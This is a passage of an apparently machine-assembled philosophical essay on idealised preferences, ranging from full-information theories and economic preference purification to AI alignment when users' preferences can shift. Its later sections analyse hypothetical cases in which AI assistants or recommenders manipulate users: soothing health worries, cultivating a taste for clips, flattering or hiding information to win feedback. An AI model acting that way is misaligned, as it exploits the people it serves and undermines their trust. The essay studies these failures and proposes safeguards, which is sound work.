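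The AI would act on these predicted wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky named three possible problems with a prediction. It may have a wide "spread", meaning that the AI cannot tell which of several wishes a person would end up with. The person's wishes may be a "muddle", because they conflict. Or the wish may be at a great "distance" from anything the AI could explain to the person as she is now. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to do little where the prediction was uncertain, so his proposal deliberately leaves gaps.

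These tests can give different results for the same desire. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. Suppose that vividly picturing the suffering would make her want it more, but she would still hate having the desire. Her desire would survive Brandt's therapy, so he would have to call it rational. On Lewis's account, however, she doesn't value the suffering.

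### One mind and many lives

To rank two careers, an adviser has to know what pursuing each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could know this about all the lives a person might lead. Descriptions are not enough, since a hearing person could read every report about deafness without knowing what being deaf is like. The adviser therefore seems to need to have experienced each life.

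If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will change what the later ones are like. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first kiss after several others. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The earlier lives would then not change what the later ones are like, but the adviser's judgments of the lives might have differed from one life to the next, and the adviser would need some way to combine them.

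Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that a person's character affects how she responds to information. A timid woman and a bold one may both remember a dangerous voyage in detail, but what frightens one may thrill the other. An adviser comparing the voyage with a quiet life at home must also have some character, which will affect her response to both memories. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati also holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, so an adviser changed by experiencing thousands of lives may no longer represent her.

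Beaulieu (1997) replies that people have ideals about what kind of person to be, and that the adviser can start partly from these ideals. According to *Against utilitarianism*, he also thinks that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate very different viewpoints. This makes the adviser less alien, but a new life can also change a person's ideals. For example, a woman who wants to be bold may stop wanting this after a few years of danger.

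Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern also discusses, denies that the adviser has to take up each viewpoint. He thinks that factual knowledge about a life is enough to assess it, and that knowing what something is like does not by itself include an evaluation. Loeb doubted that a human mind could take in so much information without breaking the laws of psychology. Gwern answers that physics allows minds very different from ours. An adviser with such a mind may be able to remember everything, but is also less like the person whose values are in question. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's argument that the limitations idealisation removes help to shape how people value things. Someone who already knew how each of her friendships would end might not value friendship the way people do.

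A more promising reply is that the adviser can make mistakes. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. One reader of Gwern's post says anybody can see that a day spent with a good book is better than a day of beatings by angry baboons. Another answers that solving one easy case does not prove that every case has a solution. Both are right, because many comparisons between lives survive Sobel's argument, but it does count against a complete ranking of all lives. If the adviser can make mistakes, its ranking also cannot be what makes a life good, because there must be something independent of the ranking for the adviser to be mistaken about.

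### Presentation and order

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman raised the problem that even a single fact may affect a person's desires differently depending on whether it appears in a photograph, a table of figures or a story. Brandt asked for vivid information, but that does not settle which medium or wording to use, such as whether to state a treatment's survival rate or its mortality rate.

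The adviser could receive the information in every form, but it would have to come in some sequence, and the sequence may matter too. A step is anything that improves the agent, such as learning a fact or living through an experience. The agent will end up with the same ranking whichever steps it takes if two conditions hold.

- Improvement ends: every sequence of steps eventually reaches a state that no further step would change.
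- Order does not matter: if some steps lead from the agent's state x to y, and others lead from x to z, then further steps can bring y and z to a common state w.

To see why, suppose the agent could end in either of two states, y or z. The condition about order implies that further steps would bring both to the same state w. But no step changes an end state, so y and z must both be w. The condition that improvement ends guarantees that an end state exists.

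Computer scientists call these conditions "termination" and "confluence", and use them to check whether a set of rules for simplifying expressions always gives the same answer. For example, in (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) we can work out either bracket first and still get 10. Max Newman proved in 1942 that if every sequence ends, we only need to check the condition about order for pairs of single steps from the same state.

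The order in which an agent has experiences can affect the values she ends up with, whereas the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum. Suppose the graduate begins by valuing law and the orchestra at 5 each, and improves her knowledge by spending a year in each career. Whichever career she tries first gains 4 points, because she comes to it with an open mind. The other gains only 1, because she compares it with the one she has come to love.

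| Order of experiences | Law | Orchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Law, then the orchestra | 9 | 6 |
| The orchestra, then law | 6 | 9 |

Improvement ends after two years, when she has spent a year in law and a year in the orchestra. She then prefers whichever career she tried first. Nothing in her original state makes either order the right one.

A defender of idealisation could add a step in which the graduate learns how the order affected her. If she decides that it biased her and removes both gains, she returns to 5 and 5 by either route, and order no longer matters. But she may not see the effect as a bias. People love their home towns because they happened to grow up there, and most don't regard this as an error. If the graduate still prefers her first career after learning why, the result still depends on the order.

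Theorists could instead combine the two results. Averaging them gives each career 7.5, which makes her indifferent. If theorists count only the preferences that appear in both results, her ranking has a gap between the careers. The results do not determine which method is correct.

The condition that improvement ends can also fail. Carlsmith imagines defining a person's values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. If a utility went from 5 to 7, then to 6, 6.5 and 6.25, with each change half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, it would never stop changing, but it would approach 6⅓, and a theorist could use that number. If it alternated between 5 and 7 forever, there would be no such number.

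### Why an improved version should have authority

Idealisation would need a justification even if it gave a single ranking. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch compared it to checking a watch. If a woman wants to know the time, she has reason to make sure her watch's battery is charged, because the time does not depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, Enoch argued, we have a reason to improve a person's desires if they help her detect what is good. On the theories in question, her desires make things good, so their defenders cannot appeal to this reason.

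Enoch granted that idealised desires may give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but objected that adjusting a theory until its verdicts look right is ad hoc. He also argued that the ideas that attract people to desire-based theories favour actual desires. For example, Railton held that a person's good must not be alien to her, and the person it must suit is the actual one.

Sobel replies by comparing idealisation to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might clean the taster's palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. The experimenter doesn't need an opinion about which flavour the taster ought to like. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking still settles which is her favourite. Idealisation likewise gives an agent an accurate impression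 of other options. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart only because she misunderstands what the marriage would be like, she desires the marriage as she imagines it.

He also denies that only actual desires suit the actual person. For example, a visitor to a town asks local people where to eat, though their answer may give her a new desire. It would be very strange for her to refuse to ask because that desire might be alien to her.

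This is a good answer for accurate information, which people already have reason to care about whatever outcome they want. But it does not justify all five versions. Smith's adviser needs coherent desires, and Yudkowsky's people must be more like the people they wish they were. Someone can have a perfectly accurate view of two outcomes and still have incoherent desires about them, so a theorist needs another reason to require coherence.

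Sobel's rationale also requires that an agent can form an accurate impression of the options, and he accepts that a theory which cannot promise this loses the rationale's support. Experimenters can vary the order of ice creams because the taste of one soon fades, but the experience of a year in an orchestra does not fade in the same way. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, but acknowledges that serious objections remain. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, was not persuaded by Sobel's reply.

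### Choosing among idealisations

Carlsmith used to treat idealisation as his best guess about what makes things valuable, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a part of its program reserved for its goal. Engineers could make the robot cleverer while leaving that part alone, and check afterwards that it still had the same goal. But they would not need to idealise the robot to find out what it values, because they could read the goal. People have no such part. Their beliefs, habits and desires are mixed together, which makes it harder to improve them without changing their values. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a ranking.

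Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect patterns of light, for reasons the actual Carlsmith cannot understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became this being, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something that matters to him or has become alien to him.

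The same difficulty is clearer in the more ordinary case of an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no false statements or mistakes in logic. He may think of it as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to include the novel, and the facts don't show whether its effect would be an improvement.

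The person's own views about reflection may not settle which influences to allow. People are often as undecided about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and their answers may depend on what they read last week. Even a clear view about reflection is one preference among many. Suppose a man trusts a method of reflection that gives great weight to consistency, and then learns that it would make him stop caring about his friends. He could give up his friends, but he could just as sensibly lose confidence in the method.

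Asking which method he would choose after reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how he reflects. He could require a method that anyone who had followed it would choose again, but this excludes very little. If a cult brainwashes someone into wanting only paperclips, he may be grateful for the brainwashing because it led him to what he now considers the only worthwhile goal. He endorses his new ranking, but that gives his earlier self no reason to adopt it.

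Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of idealisation. The first is that different methods might converge if people applied them for long enough, though nobody has shown this. The second is that we can tolerate some disagreement, as we tolerate vagueness about who is bald. Probably none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Idealisation can therefore identify some mistakes, but someone still has to decide which idealised selves are plausible. And if we count only the preferences that all of those selves share, we get a ranking with gaps, like the ranking of a graduate whose two utility functions disagree. The gaps will include many of the hard choices that led people to imagine an idealised agent.

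Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may choose to follow. A friend of his worried about having an idealised self like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject this self and whatever in him had led to it. If this is right, a person sometimes has to create part of her ranking by choosing, because facts about what she would want in other circumstances do not fully determine it.

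### True preferences in economics

Economists have their own version of the proposal. Experiments show that people's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant, such as how a shop displays its goods. Lecouteux (2021) explains in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics* that this is a problem for economists who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If a person chooses fruit over cake in one layout and cake over fruit in another, her choices do not reveal which would satisfy her better.

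The main response has been to treat such departures from rational choice theory as mistakes. Economists then try to work out a person's "true" preferences, the ones her choices would reveal without psychological biases. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, suggested in 2003 that people make poor choices that they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. Daniel Hausman calls the general method preference purification.

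In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this method relies on an implausible picture of a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, the inner agent has coherent preferences, but the shell distorts them before they lead to choices. Removing the distortions would leave the coherent preferences.

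Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is displayed most prominently, and ask what he would choose if he had unlimited powers of attention and reasoning and perfect self-control. He would know what cake and fruit contain and how each would affect his health. But seeing the cake at the front of the counter might still make him want it more, and seeing the fruit there on another day might do the same. He would have made no error in reasoning on either day. To call one of the choices a mistake, an economist has to assume that the customer has a true ranking that takes no account of the display, which is what the economist needs to show.

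An economist also can't remove the influence of the display to find out what the customer prefers. Sunstein and Thaler stress that no arrangement is neutral, because something always has to come first. The economist could average the customer's choices over all the layouts, or trust the ones the customer makes when calm, but either method involves a further decision about what should count.

Some errors are easy to identify without assuming an inner rational agent. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who wants gin is about to drink a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. He would never choose petrol if he knew. The economist Douglas Bernheim builds a narrower theory on cases like this. He accepts that people may form many of their preferences in the situation where they choose. He counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood how the options led to outcomes and would otherwise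 have consistently chosen another available option. This removes errors in derived preferences, but it leaves the cafeteria customer with two conflicting choices, because he understood both options on both days.

Lecouteux traces the dispute to different ideas of the self. An economist who thinks of a person as a single rational agent will see context-dependent choices as a sign that something has interfered with that person. On what Lecouteux calls the socio-historical view, a person's history and surroundings help make her who she is, so the same choices may be as much her own as any others, and removing every influence would leave nobody to have preferences.

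Sugden has proposed that economists stop looking for true preferences and judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have. He shows that, even if people's preferences are inconsistent, competitive markets in equilibrium give them as much opportunity as possible, in the sense that nobody's set of options could grow without another person's shrinking. His approach lets economists compare institutions without knowing what the cafeteria customer really prefers, but it means giving up the attempt to find a ranking for him.

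### The nearest stable preferences

Idealisation can also start from the agent's own efforts to become consistent. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong observes that an agent whose preferences make it lose resources for nothing is under pressure to change them. He therefore proposes research into which stable preferences such an agent would converge to, and whether they would keep the features that made the original ones attractive. The post presents no new results.

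The traveller with circular preferences shows why the answer may not be unique. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking, but each reversal produces a different one. If we measure distance by the number of preferences reversed, all three rankings are equally close to her current preferences.

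| Preference reversed | New ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam over Cardiff | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
| Cardiff over Bangkok | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff |
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |

All three rankings are equally near, and each puts a different city first. If one of her preferences is weaker than the others, we could reverse that one, but we would then need to know how strong her preferences are as well as what they are.

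Armstrong describes two ways an agent without practical limits could avoid losses. It could choose a complete plan for every situation at the outset, so that it makes only one choice. Or it could follow its existing preferences, keep a record of its decisions, and depart from those preferences whenever the next step would bring a loss with no gain. Suppose the traveller keeps such a record. If she starts with a ticket to Amsterdam, she pays to swap it for Bangkok and then for Cardiff, and refuses to pay to return to Amsterdam. If she starts with a ticket to Bangkok, she swaps it for Cardiff and then for Amsterdam, and stops there. She avoids going in a circle in both cases, but where she ends up depends on her starting ticket.

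Real agents have limited memory and cannot foresee every situation. Armstrong thinks that how they would become stable depends on their preferences, their preferences about how to change, which resources they lack, and how many related decisions they face. The pressure to become consistent ranges from none for an agent that makes one decision in its life to a great deal for one that makes trillions.

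Armstrong mentions two early findings. An agent that looks only for good-enough options could turn into almost any kind of agent, and an agent that roughly maximises the expected value of a utility function u might become an exact maximiser of a different function. Making an agent more consistent can therefore produce a complete and stable ranking that does not represent what the agent originally valued. Armstrong treats completeness as a trivial assumption, so he does not explain why an agent with gaps in its ranking would have to fill them.

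## Helping people whose preferences the help may change

Armstrong's agents change their preferences to become consistent. A person's preferences can also change because someone else is trying to satisfy them. A friend, a government or an AI system trying to help a person has to find out what she prefers, and the help may then change her preferences.

### Approval that a nudge creates

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. A nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, so a natural test is whether they approve of it afterwards.

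L. A. Paul and Sunstein argued in 2019 that this test fails when a nudge leads to an experience that changes what people value. Suppose an official can send the woman who is deciding whether to adopt letters from happy parents or from happy childless people, and either set would settle her decision. If she adopts, she will come to prefer parenthood and be glad of the parents' letters. If she stays childless, she will still prefer that and be glad of the letters from childless people. The official will have her approval either way, so it can't help him choose which letters to send.

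Pettigrew's replacement, in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022), draws on his advice for a person's own decisions, which is to use a weighted average of the values she holds at different times. The official would then count both the woman's present objection and her later approval. But the official would have to choose the weights for her, and the verdict can depend on that choice.

### A reward function that depends on the person

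*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for AI systems. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice would end up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

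Researchers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) measures how good the step was for the person. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. R never changes, so using this model means assuming that the person's preferences don't either.

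Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's action a affects both the next state s′ and the next θ. The system influences the person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

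The model therefore counts a change in belief as a change in reward. Carroll and colleagues would rather treat beliefs separately, but existing methods for learning what people want do not reliably distinguish beliefs from preferences.

Several reward functions can now evaluate the same action, so developers have to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | How it evaluates what the system does |
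|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by the θ the person has at that step |
| Final | Every step by the θ she has at the end |
| Initial | Every step by the θ she has at the start |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the θs she might have had then without the system, weighted by probability |
| Constrained real-time | As for real-time, but only among policies that leave the development of her θ unchanged |
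| Myopic | Each step by the θ she has then, ignoring later steps |
| Privileged | Every step by one θ considered correct, such as an idealised agent's |
| ParetoUD | By all the θs she could have: each must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other policy may be better for some θ and worse for none |

### A recommender that can change its viewer's taste

Suppose a video service chooses what to recommend to a woman on each of three evenings. It has some decent documentaries and an endless supply of short clips. She prefers documentaries, but an evening of clips would give her a taste for clips, a taste the service can satisfy more easily. An evening with a documentary would bring back her old preference.

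| | Documentary | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 5 | 2 |
| Taste after an evening of clips | 1 | 7 |

If the service goes by her present taste, three documentaries score 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and three evenings of clips score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so it recommends documentaries.

If it goes by the taste she has at each moment, the documentaries still score 15. The clips score 2 on the first evening and 7 on each of the other two, for a total of 16, so it recommends clips.

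If the recommender scores the plans by her final taste, the clips score 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, because she will end up liking them. Documentaries again score 15, so it recommends clips by a wider margin. A mix of the two scores lower than the best plan under each of the three objectives.

Under the moment-by-moment objective, changing her taste loses 3 points on the first evening and gains 2 on every later one. Over two evenings, documentaries would score higher, 10 to 9. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will bring the change about.

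Shortening the system's planning horizon only partly solves the problem. Clickbait gets a recommender more clicks today but erodes users' trust, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. If the service ranks options by the user's final tastes, clips still score higher, 7 to 5, even when it plans for a single evening.

Going by initial preferences also has dangers. If the service first measures the woman's taste after she has come to like clips, it will keep recommending them, and if she drifts back to documentaries, it will try to change her taste again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

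An assistant that follows a person's initial preferences can also change them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant persuades him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted this, and its score does not fall however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing methods, with some simplification. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the final objective, because people compare answers after reading them. People may then prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information from them. This problem is separate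 from any instability in their judgments.

Adding up rewards from different moments can even override a preference that a person never loses. In another of their examples, a system can influence someone or leave him alone. In his original state, he rates being influenced 0 and being left alone 5. Once influenced, he rates them 20 and 25, so he always prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone throughout scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

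The second state ranks higher only because its numbers are higher. As with the parent self's utilities, this ranking depends on a common zero point, which the preferences do not determine.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now gives 10 to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him the theories. As a believer, he would give −100 to the first and 100 to the second.

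Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise, which would give her energy. When tired, she rates being urged at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she rates being urged at 100 and being left alone at −100.

The rewards and the effects of each action are the same in both cases, so any objective that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike. Yet it seems clearly wrong to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and at least arguable that the trainer should urge Diana to exercise. One plausible difference is that Bob would change by acquiring false beliefs, while Diana would change by exercising. The reward functions leave this out, so they don't fully describe what matters to Bob and Diana.

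ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues introduce, avoids having to judge which influences are legitimate. It requires the system to do nothing to Bob or Diana, since both now object to any influence. It allows influence when all of a person's possible selves agree. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

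Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD will often permit only inaction. Taylor's case shows that it may also leave the most important question open. All the selves agree that Taylor should choose something, but the cook and the teacher disagree about what, and the system would be filling a gap in Taylor's ranking with no reason to favor either choice.

### Standards for a role

Perhaps developers should stop trying to decide which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what they care about. Using a utility function also means assuming that people can weigh all their values against each other. When preferences change or conflict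 between situations, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains the first point by distinguishing thin concepts from thick ones. A thin concept such as "bad" evaluates something while hardly describing it, whereas a thick concept such as "cruel" or "dishonest" does both. A system that knows only that Bob gives −100 to one kind of video can infer little about what else he would reject. If it also knows that he objects because the videos are dishonest, it could infer that he would object to a fabricated news story too.

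Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A specialised system would follow the norms of its task, and a general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant. Li gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis. An AI system that pooled their preferences could lose this difference, which matters for assisting with either job.

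The video service might adopt a standard based on what people expect of a librarian. A good librarian finds what a reader asks for and sometimes suggests something unfamiliar, but does not try to make the reader easier to please. A service that followed this standard would reject the plan to change the woman's taste without first having to decide whether her present or later taste should count.

Such a rule has some public support. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. The other respondents did not necessarily welcome influence.

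Negotiating standards does not entirely avoid the original problem, because people will argue for standards partly on the basis of what they want, and AI systems may already have shaped those wants. Li adds that the results may depend on how well a community can organise such discussions, which could make existing inequalities worse.

### Putting the standard into the ranking

A defender of preferences can reply that the models described outcomes too crudely. If the woman objects to a service that sets out to change her taste, "clips, after the service worked on me" can be a different outcome from "clips, after I discovered them myself". A ranking of these more detailed outcomes could then include the librarian's standard.

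Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this reply. For any method of scoring complete histories, which record every state, action and θ, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function and exactly the same best policies. Each state in this process includes the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the history's score. So if a scoring method treats Bob and Diana differently because of how each would change, a fixed reward function can do so too.

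The defender is therefore right that, in principle, one ranking of histories can represent the verdicts of a role-based standard. But the theorem assumes a method of scoring histories and doesn't help anyone choose one. Developers must decide that deception counts against a history before the ranking can penalise it.

There are also too many histories to ask the woman about each one. Four numbers described her tastes for documentaries and clips, but over thirty evenings there are more than a billion possible sequences of them. Developers would need a general rule for scoring these sequences, such as a standard for the service's role. The reasons behind that standard also apply to cases nobody has listed, which a bare ranking doesn't cover.

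The service could also ask the woman how she feels about changes to her taste. Carroll and colleagues note that their model expresses such attitudes only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. Suppose the woman's present reward function subtracts 4 points if the service gives her a taste for clips. Under the moment-by-moment objective, three evenings of clips now score 16 − 4 = 12, so the service recommends documentaries.

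This protects her only over a short period. Over five evenings, the documentaries score 25 and the clips score 2 − 4 + 4 × 7 = 26, so the service changes her taste. Adding her objection to the total allows later enjoyment to outweigh it. If she means that the service should not change her taste however much she would enjoy the result, her objection has to be a constraint on what the service may do.

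### Limits on how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose constraints of this kind. They assume that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and ask how developers can govern that influence. The system would estimate the person's well-being and try to improve it, subject to five requirements.

- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
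- Reflective endorsement: she should not strongly regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her options.

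The requirement about false beliefs would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the test for nudges, because the woman who has come to love clips will endorse the evenings she spent watching them. It therefore needs the other requirements, especially the limit on influence, to rule out approval that the system has manufactured.

Kanwal and Tran define that limit by measuring, at each step, the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under the comparison policy. No distance may exceed δ, and their sum may not exceed a budget B. Suppose a person's liking for clips runs from 0 to 10 and would stay at 2 without the service. If the service raises it to 8 for one evening, that uses 6 points of the budget. If the service raises it to 3 for thirty evenings, that uses 30 points. With a δ of 6 and a B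 of 10, the service is allowed to cause the large, brief change but not the small, lasting one. That seems wrong for someone who is slowly learning to enjoy opera, because that change is also small and lasting.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far they are from the preferences used for comparison, so a system could change them by the full amount allowed in one step. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss the influence of a service that is equally likely to push a political moderate towards either extreme, because her expected position can stay in the middle. Developers could correct both faults by measuring changes between steps and comparing the full range of possible results.

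The comparison policy is harder to choose. For a video service, the natural comparison might be no recommendations, while for an AI tutor Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. They accept that a comparison with no intervention is unsuitable if someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. Helping an addict may require greatly changing what he wants. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework does not determine what an AI system should do until someone decides which changes are improvements.

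Preserving a person's ability to change her mind may require fewer such decisions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system can pursue a person's stated aim while gradually making it harder for her to revise that aim. It argues that people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse, leave or reconsider, and a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. The video service could keep documentaries easy to find and let the woman turn off its recommendations, without deciding which of her tastes is better.

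Still, people sometimes want fewer options. Alice first asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, much as Parfit's nobleman asked his wife never to revoke his document. If the assistant always lets Alice change her mind, it cannot give her the help she originally asked for.
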